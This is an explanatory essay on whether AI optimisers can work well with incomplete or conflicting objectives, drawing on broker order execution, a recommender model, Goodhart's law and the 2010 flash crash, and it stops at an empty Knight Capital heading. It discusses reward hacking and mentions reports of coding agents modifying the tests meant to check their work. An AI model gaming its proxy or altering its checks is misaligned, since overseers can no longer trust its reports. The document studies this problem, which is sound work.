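# Whether AI systems can reliably optimise incomplete or conflicting objectives: evidence from trading and matching

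## The question and its terms

Optimisation means searching a decision-maker's available actions for the one that scores best on a stated measure. Computer programs now do this across much of the economy, working out when and where to sell a pension fund's shares, which pupil gets a place at which school, and which driver collects which passenger. Engineers know a great deal about how to search well, but they have a harder time when the measure is poor. In most industries it is poor, because the people who set it left something out, stand to gain from a different result, or disagree about what they want. Whether AI systems can optimise reliably under those conditions is partly an empirical question, and trading and matching are good places to study it because both leave records of who got what.

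### One order to sell

Suppose a pension fund asks its broker to sell 100,000 shares today "at a good price". The best bid is $20.00 a share, but only for a few thousand shares, and anyone who sells the whole lot at once has to accept lower and lower bids. The broker's program compares plans that vary how many shares to sell each minute and on which exchange. It estimates what each plan would bring in and selects the best one. The program is an *optimiser*, and the formula it uses to rank the plans, such as the average price per share, is its *objective function*. The fund also needs every share sold by the close. A requirement like this is a *constraint*, and the program discards any plan that would leave shares unsold, however high its average price.

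The fund is the *principal*, the term *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses for the user, designer or company on whose behalf an agent acts. The *stakeholders* are a wider group that includes the buyers, the fund's pensioners, and other holders of the same shares, who lose when a clumsy sale lowers the price. Most stakeholders had no say in the formula.

"A good price" still has to be turned into a formula. The fund would like to compare its sale with the best sale it could have made, but nobody can observe that best sale. The broker can observe the best bid at the moment of each small sale, and scores the program against it. This score is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the purpose. It works tolerably until the program's own selling pushes the bid from $20.00 to $19.70. A sale at $19.71 then counts as a cent better than the market, although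 the fund gets 29 cents less than the morning price.

Regulators have not turned the phrase into a formula either. In the United States, *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning*, a rule of the broker regulator FINRA, requires a price "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". It lists factors for brokers to consider, including speed, size, transaction costs and the customer's needs, but gives them no weights. The European Union's MiFID II directive has a similar list in its article *Obligation to execute orders on terms most favourable to the client*. That list ends with "any other consideration relevant to the execution of the order", and a specific instruction from the client overrides all of it. In the 2026 request for comment *Regulatory Notice 26-15*, FINRA asked, among other things, how a broker should weigh a better price at one venue against a higher access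 fee there, and whether firms use AI to route orders. A program needs a number for the trade-off between price and fee, so whoever configures it has to choose one.

### Three defects

In the simplest version of the case, the fund wants only money today, the formula captures that, the broker has no other interest, and nobody else is selling. We can then change these facts one at a time.

If the fund has another 400,000 shares to sell next week, it also cares about keeping that from other traders, but the formula has no term for this. The program posts large visible orders because they bring in slightly more today, other traders notice, and the fund gets a worse price next week. The formula is an *incomplete objective*, meaning that it omits something its owner cares about. FINRA's list does not mention leaked information by name, though "customer needs and expectations" may cover it, and FINRA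 is now asking whether the list should name it.

Gaps like this are normal. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract and point out that economists and lawyers gave up on complete contracts decades ago. An agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday looks complete but doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People leave such things out because they didn't foresee them, drafting costs more than it seems worth, or no court could check the facts. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose until they have better information.

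Even if the gap in the fund's formula is filled, the broker may have a reason to change the formula. If one trading venue pays the broker for every order sent there, the broker gains by adding a small bonus for that venue, and the program will faithfully optimise the altered formula. This is a *misaligned incentive*, a reward that lets someone acting for you gain by working against your purpose. American brokers owe their clients a duty of loyalty, and FINRA has repeatedly told them that such payments may not interfere with it. AI researchers often use "misaligned" for incomplete objectives as well, as in the title of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper. The two problems need separate names because they need separate remedies. Adding what is missing from the formula fixes an incomplete objective, but it doesn't stop a broker who profits from ignoring the formula.

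In the last case, the broker is honest and has a second client, also with 100,000 shares of the same company to sell. One large buyer will take 100,000 shares at $20.00, and everyone else bids $19.80. However the broker divides the large buyer's order between the two funds, total proceeds are $3.98 million, so a program told to maximise the total has no basis for choosing a division, even though the choice can shift up to $20,000 from one fund to the other. The funds have *conflicting objectives*, goals that nobody can meet in full at once. Every division that fills the large buyer's order lies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of outcomes in which no goal can do better without another doing worse. Choosing among them requires a *trade-off weight*, a number for how much of one goal to give up for a unit of the other. If the weight values the first fund's dollar even slightly above the second's,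 the program will fill the large buyer's order entirely with the first fund's shares.

Software faults and wrong predictions look like these defects from outside. A program that sends the same order twice has a software fault, and one that holds shares back because it forecasts a rise has made a wrong prediction if the price falls. A rough test is to imagine that the code ran as written and every forecast came true. Only the three defects would remain. They could even get worse, because a program that predicted other traders perfectly would also find the profitable plans that the fund would have forbidden had it thought of them.

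In practice people do mix them up. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 50 simulated airline customer service tasks. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of these tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser's team kept only the sound tasks, accuracy rose and the agents' confidence matched their results much better, so some of the apparent overconfidence had come from faulty scoring.

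### What "reliably" can mean

Rabanser and colleagues take their idea of reliability from aviation and nuclear power. They ask whether an agent gets the same result on repeated runs, handles small changes in its instructions and tools, accurately predicts when it is likely to fail, and causes limited harm when it fails. They tested 15 language models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and found that accuracy had improved greatly over two years but reliability had improved only slightly.

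This is useful, but it measures how dependably an agent carries out a task, and they concede that an agent could score well throughout while pursuing goals its user never intended. A program that favours the paying venue on every single order is perfectly consistent. A poor objective calls for other tests, and four of them cover most of what people seem to mean:

- the results are good on average;
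- the worst results are tolerable;
- the results stay good when a stronger optimiser works on the same objective;
- people notice failures in time to correct them.

The average is the easiest to measure and probably the least informative. Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. Success nine times in ten gives 0.64, and success half the time gives 0. Failure every time gives 1, the highest score, because a user can plan around a task that always fails. An average success rate hides these differences between tasks. It also hides differences between people, since a broker's average client may do well while one kind of client always does badly.

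Averages also hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would still look fine on average, so Rabanser and colleagues keep harm out of their overall score. American aviation regulators set a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes AI agents' failures as mostly benign, with a few catastrophic ones. A short trial can easily miss the catastrophic failures.

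The least familiar of the four is whether results survive a stronger optimiser. Call the proxy *M* and the thing the principal values *V*. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that even if *M* and *V* rise together in past data, the plan with the highest expected *M* need not have the highest expected *V*, because a hard search reaches plans unlike anything in that data. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes this in the training of language models, where a high proxy score goes with real quality early on, but later the model reaches unfamiliar kinds of output whose scores depend mainly on superficial features.

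How much harm optimising a proxy does depends on the proxy's errors. We can treat each plan's proxy score as its true value plus an error. If large errors are rare compared with large true values, the plans with the very highest scores are good ones. If large errors are more common, those plans mostly owe their scores to measurement error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes a regime in which further optimisation merely becomes useless from a worse one in which the expected true value falls as the proxy score rises. Neither is inevitable, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* states explicitly that stronger optimisation does not always hurt. Finding out whether it hurts in a given case requires comparing weaker and stronger optimisers on the same objective, not just testing one program at one strength.

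Engineers already measure how well failures are noticed and corrected, using the mean time to detect a fault, the mean time to repair it, and how often a rollback works. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* applies these measures to systems that act on the world. The American rule requires brokers who don't review execution order by order to review it at least quarterly, and FINRA tells them to consider whether their business calls for more frequent reviews. A program that sends thousands of orders a day can make many bad sales in a quarter, and changing the routing later does not undo them.

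### Four views of the problem

One view is that stronger optimisation makes the results of a bad objective worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a version of this. Under certain conditions, endlessly optimising a fixed formula that omits something the principal values leaves the principal worse off without limit. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make the newest formal case in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a fixed formula that scores outcomes, so any harm comes from its competence. For the result to be safe, the formula must carry enough information about the designer's real preferences. The amount required is roughly the information needed to identify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer must identify. The designer must identify many because most will turn out to be unreachable.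 In their example of a program that maintains software for a power grid, that number might be in the millions or billions.

The basic theorem assumes that the value of one outcome is independent of the values of similar ones. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping outcomes, and argue that the multiplier can stay just as large. But it shrinks when some broad group of outcomes is nearly always achievable, and "sold today at a decent price" may well be such a group.

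Others think that constraints and revision make rough objectives good enough in practice. Marklund and colleagues themselves offer some support for this view. They acknowledge that most known cases of programs exploiting a flawed objective were benign and that designers can usually patch the flaw. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a formula carrying very little information can do better than no AI, provided the designer limits the optimisation enough. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the principal gains if it can update the formula at intervals. FINRA takes a similar position on its standard for brokers, which dates from 1968 and has never been a formula. Its preliminary opinion is that the standard still works, though a regulator's opinion of its own rule is weak evidence. The real disagreement with the first camp is about speed. Designers can close any single loophole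 once they have seen it, but the pessimists argue that there are too many to list beforehand.

A third position is that the rules of the market matter more than any agent's objective. A classic result in economics supports this position. In a perfectly competitive market where people can trade everything, self-interested trading reaches the Pareto frontier without anyone aiming for it. Real markets fall well short of those conditions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield emphasise institutions such as courts and social norms, which fill the gaps in human contracts. For example, a worker hired to carry boxes walks around a vase even though the contract never mentioned it, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes knocks it over. They conclude that AI systems will need similar outside support, which is a weaker claim than saying that rules matter more than objectives.

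Share trading may soon offer a test, because in June 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to drop a rule that since 2005 has largely barred trading venues from executing a sale below the best protected bid on another exchange. The broker's duty to the client would remain, but the same program with the same formula would have more plans to choose from.

Finally, some hold that a conflict between people is not an optimisation problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, drawing on the economists Kenneth Arrow and Amartya Sen, argue that individual preferences alone cannot produce a coherent measure of social welfare, so people have to decide collectively which values to pursue. Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, apply this argument to language models. They want the objective, which a few engineers specify today, to be chosen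 through continuing public deliberation. Once people have decided whom to protect, they still see a use for formulas, including ones designed to protect the worst-off group. On this view, the broker's program can report that a given division of the buyer costs one fund $20,000, but somebody else must decide which fund should bear that cost.

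## Incomplete objectives

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make the clearest mathematical case against leaving things out of an objective. In their model, a program improves the world in small steps, but eventually it can increase one good thing only by reducing another. Their proof that such omissions cause harm applies in practice only where its conditions hold.

### The model and its two theorems

A state of the world, *s*, consists of *L* numbers called attributes, one for each thing the principal cares about. For the pension fund these might be today's proceeds and secrecy about next week's sale. The proxy covers only *J* of the attributes, with *J* < *L*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that:

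- the principal's utility, *U*(*s*), is continuous and rises with every attribute;
- resources are limited, so that only states with *R*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible, where *R* is continuous and also rises with every attribute;
- each attribute *i* has a floor, *b*ᵢ, below which it cannot go;
- the proxy is continuous, rises with each attribute it covers, ignores the rest and never changes;
- the program moves gradually through feasible states and eventually pushes the proxy as high as it can go.

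If the world settles into a final state *f*, every attribute *k* that the proxy omits ends at its floor, so *f*ₖ = *b*ₖ (Theorem 1). If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the program could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy covers. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final. This isn't necessarily a disaster, since an attribute's floor may be tolerable.

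Theorem 2 gives the condition under which fully optimising a proxy can drive utility arbitrarily low. The condition is that, for every level of utility *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u*, {*s* : *R*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u*}, is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than *u*. The condition holds if and only if, for every *u*, every proxy of the kind described and every omitted attribute *k*, there is a number *B* such that full optimisation brings utility down to *u* or lower whenever the floor *b*ₖ is below *B*.

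The proof reuses the same small trade. Because the set is compact, one of its states has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the program can move a little more from attribute *k* to an attribute in the proxy. The new state scores higher than any state in the set, so it lies outside, where utility is below *u*. A program that pursues the highest possible score therefore has to leave the set. For the converse, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the set is not compact for some *u*, one can construct a proxy and a path that bring the score to its limit while utility repeatedly returns to *u* or higher.

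A counterexample shows why the result requires compactness. Let utility be *A* + *C* and let the resource limit be *A* + *C* ≤ 10. A program that maximises *A* will keep lowering *C* forever, but each lost point of *C* allows another point of *A*, which the principal values equally, so utility stays at 10. For harm to occur, the exchange has to get worse as it continues. The paper defines an attribute's *sensitivity* as (∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*R*/∂*s*ᵢ), which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources used on it. The set is compact if every sensitivity falls towards zero, without ever rising, as its attribute grows. This version also requires *U* and *R* to be sums of separate terms, one per attribute, and the resources needed for each further unit to stay above some positive minimum. Ordinary diminishing returns often meet these conditions.

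### A recommender that improves and then gets worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a program that ranks content for users. The designers care about advertising revenue (*A*), the quality of engagement (*B*), the diversity of content (*C*) and the well-being of the community (*D*). Utility is *A* + *B* + *C* + *D*. Users' attention and screen space are finite, so the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers settle on *A* + *B* as the proxy.

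Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with plenty of diversity and well-being, and the program raises *A* and *B* together while *C* and *D* fall together.

| *A* and *B*, each | *C* and *D*, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, *C* falls by about a seventh of a point for each point gained in *A*. The rate rises to one point at (5, 5, 5, 5) and seven at (7, 7, 1, 1). The proxy score increases by the same amount for each point of *A*, so it rises from beginning to end.

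This is why early success gives no warning of the later decline. The resource limit caps utility at 20, and the program moves towards that maximum during the first part of its run. A company could run a careful trial up to that point, survey its users thoroughly, and find that the proxy and the true value had risen together throughout. The trial would go well because the neglected goods were still plentiful, but the proxy doesn't measure how plentiful they are. Choosing a different pair of attributes doesn't help, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that every pair eventually leaves the designers worse off than at the start.

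But utility ends only 1.9 points below its starting value, which is far from "arbitrarily bad", and more optimisation would not lower it further. Once *C* and *D* reach zero, pushing them below zero frees no resources, because the square of a negative number is positive. The example does not quite meet the conditions of Theorem 2, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it does. The theorem requires *R* to rise with every attribute, and a sum of squares does this only when the attributes are positive.

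Harm can grow without limit only if further neglect always frees up something and the floors are very low. For example, suppose we change the limit to *e*^*A* + *e*^*B* + *e*^*C* + *e*^*D* ≤ 4 and start with every attribute at zero, where utility is also zero. The program can now raise *A* + *B* by at most 1.39, but it will drive *C* and *D* to their floors to do it. Utility ends at about −18.6 if the floors are −10 and about −198.6 if they are −100, although the lower floors raise the proxy by less than 0.0001. The theorem's worst outcomes therefore require a program that will accept huge losses in other attributes for a negligible gain in the proxy.

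### How human contracts cope

People routinely sign incomplete contracts without comparable disasters. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield attribute this to *implied terms*, unwritten obligations that courts and social norms supply. The worker who walks around the vase expects that if she broke it, she would lose money, her job or her reputation, or at least be embarrassed. Implied terms also protect her. If her employer locks her out of the building, nobody will hold her to finishing the job. Both sides can leave gaps in the contract because they can predict roughly how an outsider would fill them.

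Ownership also fills gaps, because the owner decides anything the contract doesn't cover. In a classic economic model, joint profit is highest when the owner is the party whose decisions outside the contract matter most, and sometimes it is best to sell the firm to the agent. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest an equivalent for AI, which is to reward a program for the wider results of the business as well as for its narrow task. For example, Google's photo software once tagged Black people as gorillas. They think this probably also hurt the company's publicity, advertising revenue and recruitment, so a reward that included those results would have registered some of the harm. But a wider reward is still a proxy, and publicity changes only after the harm has occurred.

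Language models may handle incomplete objectives better than the box-moving robot, because they learn much about norms from their training text. Stańczak and colleagues doubt that current training is enough to produce *normative competence*, their term for the ability to judge what is appropriate in a given context. A model might still recommend a bar in a region that prohibits alcohol. A conventional order-execution program has no knowledge of norms, so somebody has to write into its objective or constraints whatever courts and customs would have supplied.

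### Measured and unmeasured work

Another result from economics explains why adding a good measure can make things worse. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that when a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them, strong incentives for the measured tasks draw effort away from the others. In their example, which Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield repeat, a bonus for standardised test scores leads teachers to spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may serve the school better. Similarly, mechanics who earn a bonus for each completed repair have a reason to recommend repairs that customers don't need. The employer may therefore do best to reward the measured task less strongly than it could.

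This remedy doesn't carry over directly to a program. A teacher on a fixed salary may still care about her pupils, but a program has only its formula. If that formula contains a single term, halving the term's weight leaves every choice the same. A lower weight helps only if the formula also contains something else, such as a rough measure of the neglected good. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a self-driving car with a reliable reward for speed and a much less reliable one for cooperating with other drivers. Weakening the speed reward can let the cooperation reward influence how the car drives.

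Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, restate the multitask result for AI agents. The principal gives each quality of the work a weight *w*ᵢ, and the evaluation gives each quality it covers a reward *r*ᵢ. The agent behaves as if the weight were λ*r*ᵢ + (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for a quality that the evaluation covers and (1 − λ)*w*ᵢ for one that it doesn't, where λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the evaluation drives behaviour in place of the principal's real goals. If effort is finite and has diminishing returns, the agent never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and usually puts in less.

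The size of the loss depends heavily on λ. Suppose two qualities are equally valuable, each equals the square root of the effort spent on it, and the evaluation covers only one of them, with a reward of 1. When λ is 0.5, the agent puts 80% of its effort into the evaluated quality, and the principal gets 5% less than the best possible value. When λ is 0.9, the agent puts 99% of its effort there, and the loss is 23%.

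Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking, their term for exploiting gaps in an evaluation, is a structural feature of AI systems and cannot be patched away. Their benchmark is a perfect allocation of effort, but work can fall short of that and still be much better than what came before. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a stricter definition, taken from earlier work by Skalse and colleagues, which counts only cases where optimising the proxy lowers the expected true value. Wang and Huang's main theorem does not establish that optimising the proxy has this effect.

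They also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. Ten tools make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of qualities that anyone checks falls towards zero. This seems right as a warning about how much checking is needed. But they count every quality equally and assume that a constant proportion of pairs interact. A company that checks the few interactions where most of the money is at stake could do fairly well with low coverage.

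### Goodhart's law and its four forms

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical relationships tend to collapse when policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four failures that the law covers. The trading and matching cases below are hypothetical unless stated otherwise.

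*Regressional* Goodhart is the mildest form. Anyone who selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for noise. If a fund picks the broker with the best average price last month out of fifty, it has partly selected for luck, and the broker's prices will probably be less impressive next month. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest form to overcome, because one can use standard statistics to estimate how far to discount a high score.

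In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes the system into conditions where the old relationship no longer holds. Suppose brokers have always split large orders into between 10 and 100 pieces, and more pieces meant better prices. A program trained on these records might send 10,000 tiny orders and lose the benefit to fees and an easily recognised pattern. The automated sell order of May 2010 may be a real case, since it treated trading volume as a sign of how much the market could absorb. *Embedded Agency* points out that this form is harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply outside the familiar range. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommender resembles it, although its decline is gradual.

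*Causal* Goodhart occurs when a proxy and a goal are correlated but changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. A ride-hailing company might notice that drivers who accept nearly every request also get high passenger ratings, because experienced drivers do both. If it presses new drivers to accept more requests, acceptance will rise but ratings may not. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the example of a language model whose longer answers were better only because they were more informative. Training for length then produces longer answers of the same quality. A company can detect this problem with an experiment, which is easier for a platform with thousands of drivers than for a fund with a few large orders a year.

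In *adversarial* Goodhart, someone with different goals has a reason to break the proxy. If a broker's program treats visible buy orders as a sign of demand, another trader can fake demand by posting buy orders and cancelling them before anyone sells to him. The problem is the trader's incentives as much as the incomplete formula, and more data will not fix it while he can adapt. The optimised program can also manipulate its own proxy. In 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton did not expect the models they studied to be capable enough to do this. In 2026 Marklund and colleagues cited reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work.

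### When more optimisation stays safe

Researchers have recently examined which proxies remain reliable under heavy optimisation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the frequency of large errors is critical, assuming that a plan's error is unrelated to its true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop that assumption and obtain some surprising results.

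In their safe case, the true value *V* and the error both follow bell curves, and *V* varies more than the error. The proxy *M* is the sum of the two. Among plans that score above a high threshold *m*, the expected true value is approximately

*m* × (Var(*V*) + Cov(*V*, error)) / Var(*M*).

If *V* has a variance of 4, the error has a variance of 1 and the two are unrelated, each extra point of proxy still adds about 0.8 points of true value, however high the threshold. But the correlation between proxy and true value among plans above the threshold shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign* Goodhart. A company that monitored the correlation might stop a program that was still doing good.

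In their harmful case, very large errors tend to occur when the true value is small. A trading example would be a venue whose quotes look most attractive when it is least likely to honour them. The expected true value of plans scoring above a threshold *m* then falls in proportion to 1/*m*^(*b* − 1), where a higher *b* means that huge errors are rarer. With *b* = 3, doubling the threshold cuts the true value to a quarter. Rarer huge errors make the decline faster in this example, although counting large errors alone would suggest a slower one.

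So a designer needs to know both how large a proxy's errors get and how they relate to true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi acknowledge that nobody observes the errors or the true value directly in real settings, and they leave measuring the tails of proxies in real applications to future work. For now, their results are more useful for explaining a failure than for certifying that a particular broker's or platform's proxy is safe.

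### Do the pessimists' premises hold in industry?

Pessimists who rely on Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem must assume that optimisation continues without limit, that the proxy stays fixed, and that the omitted goods compete with the included ones for resources. One reply is that industrial optimisers run within limits and constraints, and that people revise them.

Real systems have limited time to optimise: a sell order ends at the close of trading, and a dispatch program has seconds to find a driver. In the recommender example, the program has to reach 99% of the highest possible score before the designers are worse off than at the start, and many real systems probably never get that close. In the exponential version, though, a program that stops within 1% of the highest score has already lowered utility from 0 to about −7. A designer can't tell from the proxy alone which of these situations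 applies.

Marklund and colleagues formalise limited optimisation as a program that maximises λ times the expected proxy, minus a penalty for departing from a harmless default behaviour. Here λ (unrelated to Wang and Huang's) measures the pressure to optimise. They prove that a sufficiently limited program can beat having no AI, but a designer can't use the proof to choose a proxy or λ. Staying close to the default doesn't guarantee a good outcome either. Majka and El-Mhamdi report an earlier result that, with heavy-tailed rewards, there is always some behaviour with an enormous proxy score, a small penalty and a low true value.

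Companies also revise their objectives, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that regular updates can restore the gains, but something has to prompt a revision. When *A* and *B* reach 6 in the recommender example, utility is already falling while revenue and engagement still look excellent, so a company that watches only those figures has no reason to act. Surveying users about their well-being might give it one, even if the survey is too crude to serve as an objective.

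The premise that goods compete seems to me the one most likely to fail, and it has to be checked in each case. The theorem applies only if every cut in an omitted good frees something that can be used to raise the proxy. In the pension fund's case, secrecy and today's price do compete, but a program that assigns school places could not create more places by writing worse letters to families, even though clear letters matter too. The possible loss also depends on the floor for each good. The fund cannot lose more than its shares are worth, so its loss is limited, but a limit is less reassuring in organ allocation, where the floor for a patient is death.

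Constraints are the strongest part of the reply. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a program holds every omitted attribute at its starting level, gains on a suitably chosen proxy are real gains. Taken literally, this can be too strict. In the recommender example, holding *C* and *D* at 7 leaves no room to raise *A* + *B*. If the designers instead forbid *C* and *D* from falling below 5, the program stops at the best possible state. Any minimum between 1 and 7 leaves the designers at least as well off as when they started. They can set the minimum badly wrong and still benefit, but they must know that diversity and well-being matter and have some way to measure them.

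## Executing a client's trade

A seller who rushes to sell a large block of shares has to accept lower and lower bids, while one who takes a week may see the price fall for unrelated reasons. Brokers therefore split large orders into slices, and their programs decide how fast to send them. The standard formula for selling a large block includes a number that weighs the lower bids against the risk of waiting, and that number cannot come from market data.

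### Choosing a speed

Almgren and Chriss (1999), in *Optimal Execution of Portfolio Transactions*, measure a sale by its shortfall, which is the value of the shares at the starting price minus what the seller receives for them. Nobody knows the shortfall in advance, so it has an expected value, *E*, and a variance, *V*. The program looks for the schedule with the lowest

*E* + λ*V*.

Here λ is the number of dollars of expected cost that the seller would accept to remove one squared dollar of variance.

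The simplest schedule sells *X* shares at a constant rate over *T* days. Suppose that selling *X*/*T* shares a day lowers the price received by η*X*/*T* per share. Across all *X* shares, this costs η*X*²/*T*. Fees and any lasting fall in the price add to this cost, but they are about the same at every speed, so they don't affect the choice of *T*.

The risk comes from the shares still unsold. If the price of one share has a daily variance of σ², then holding *x* shares for a day adds σ²*x*² to the variance. The unsold holding falls in a straight line from *X* to zero, and the average of its square along the way is *X*²/3. The variance over the whole sale is therefore σ²*X*²*T*/3, and the program has to minimise

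η*X*²/*T* + λσ²*X*²*T*/3.

A longer sale shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *T* to zero gives −η*X*²/*T*² + λσ²*X*²/3 = 0, so the best duration is

*T* = √(3η/(λσ²)).

Quadrupling λ halves the time. Almgren and Chriss's sample order is a million shares at $50 each, in a stock that trades 5 million shares a day. Their σ is $0.95 per share over one day, and their η is 0.0000025, which means that selling 1% of the daily volume costs 12.5 cents a share. With these values, the constant-rate formula gives:

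| λ, per dollar | Best duration | Expected cost of haste | Standard deviation of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00000025 | 5.8 days | $430,000 | $1,320,000 |
| 0.000001 | 2.9 days | $870,000 | $930,000 |
| 0.000004 | 1.4 days | $1,730,000 | $660,000 |

Each row is the best constant-rate sale for a client with some particular dislike of risk. A broker can estimate η and σ from past trades, but price records don't show how much the client dislikes risk. Almgren and Chriss call the judgement partly subjective and leave it to the trader's tolerance for risk. But the money at stake is often not the trader's, and a trader who expects blame for one terrible sale has a reason to choose a high λ. A fund that makes hundreds of sales a year should usually prefer a low one, because good and bad luck can largely cancel out over that many sales.

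Anyone who dislikes risk can also do slightly better than selling at a constant rate. The exact solution is to sell fastest at the start, when the unsold holding is largest. With λ at 0.000001 and five days to sell, this plan has an expected cost of haste of about $780,000 and a standard deviation of about $860,000, both lower than in the middle row.

Almgren and Chriss acknowledge weaknesses in the formula. The best duration does not depend on *X*, so it is 2.9 days for both a thousand shares and ten million. They attribute this to their assumption that the price concession grows in proportion to the selling rate, and they suggest using a larger η for larger orders. They consider η the hardest input to estimate because it depends on temporary market conditions. They also warn that an unexpected event can disrupt any optimal schedule, and the trader then has to notice and react quickly.

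### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of the flash crash, a mutual fund company used a far cruder instruction to sell E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company, which the Los Angeles Times (2010) identified as Waddell & Reed, wanted to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it already owned. The SEC and CFTC, the American securities and futures regulators, reported their investigation in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited summary. The company's program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

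The company had made another very large sale within the previous year, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price, time and volume. The first 75,000 contracts in that sale took more than five hours to sell, whereas this time the whole sale took about 20 minutes. Traders were already nervous about Greek government debt, and the standing offers to buy E-minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion.

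High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, probably bought many of the first contracts. These firms rarely hold more than three or four thousand between them. After accumulating about 3,300, they started selling as well, and were soon passing the same contracts back and forth. In one 15-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The company's program counted all of this trading as volume, so to meet its 9% target it would have to sell about 2,400 more contracts.

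The E-mini fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41 p.m. and another 1.7% in the 15 seconds before 2:45:28, when an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) puts the whole fall at 5.1% in about 13 minutes and the rebound at 6.4% over the next 23. The program kept selling until about 2:51, when prices were already rising.

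The objective was incomplete. The company surely cared what price it got, but the formula had no term for price. It used trading volume as a proxy, which failed in the way Goodhart's law describes. The Almgren-Chriss formula would at least have included the cost of selling quickly, although an η estimated on ordinary days would have been much too low once the buyers disappeared.

How much this one order contributed to the crash is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, called the order legitimate and said it made up only 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 5% of sales in the steepest three and a half minutes of the fall. It also said the seller sold more than half of its contracts while prices were rising. CME had an interest in defending its market and a customer, but the regulators' figures support the last point, as they show that about 35,000 of the 75,000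 contracts were sold during the fall.

The order looks smaller than it was when measured as a share of total volume, because so much of that volume was traders passing contracts among themselves. The regulators also counted net purchases and sales by investors who meant to keep their new positions. Over those 13 minutes, these investors sold more than 80,000 contracts and bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000, more than the difference between the two. This makes it a strong candidate for the trigger, though we can't tell from these figures what everyone else would have done without it.

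Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders worsened the crash but didn't cause it, and that a large enough sell order can produce a crash when intermediaries hold too little in reserve. Their work doesn't independently confirm the regulators' account, which drew partly on the first version of their paper. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, present evidence, which they call suggestive, that trading between markets broke down and left the seller dependent on buyers in one place. In 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao of placing large sell orders that he never meant to fill. The futures regulator claimed in its complaint that he "directly contributed" to the crash, according to Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters*.

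Even if the order caused none of the fall, the program's objective was flawed, because the program would have kept selling at any price.

### Knight Capital's software fault

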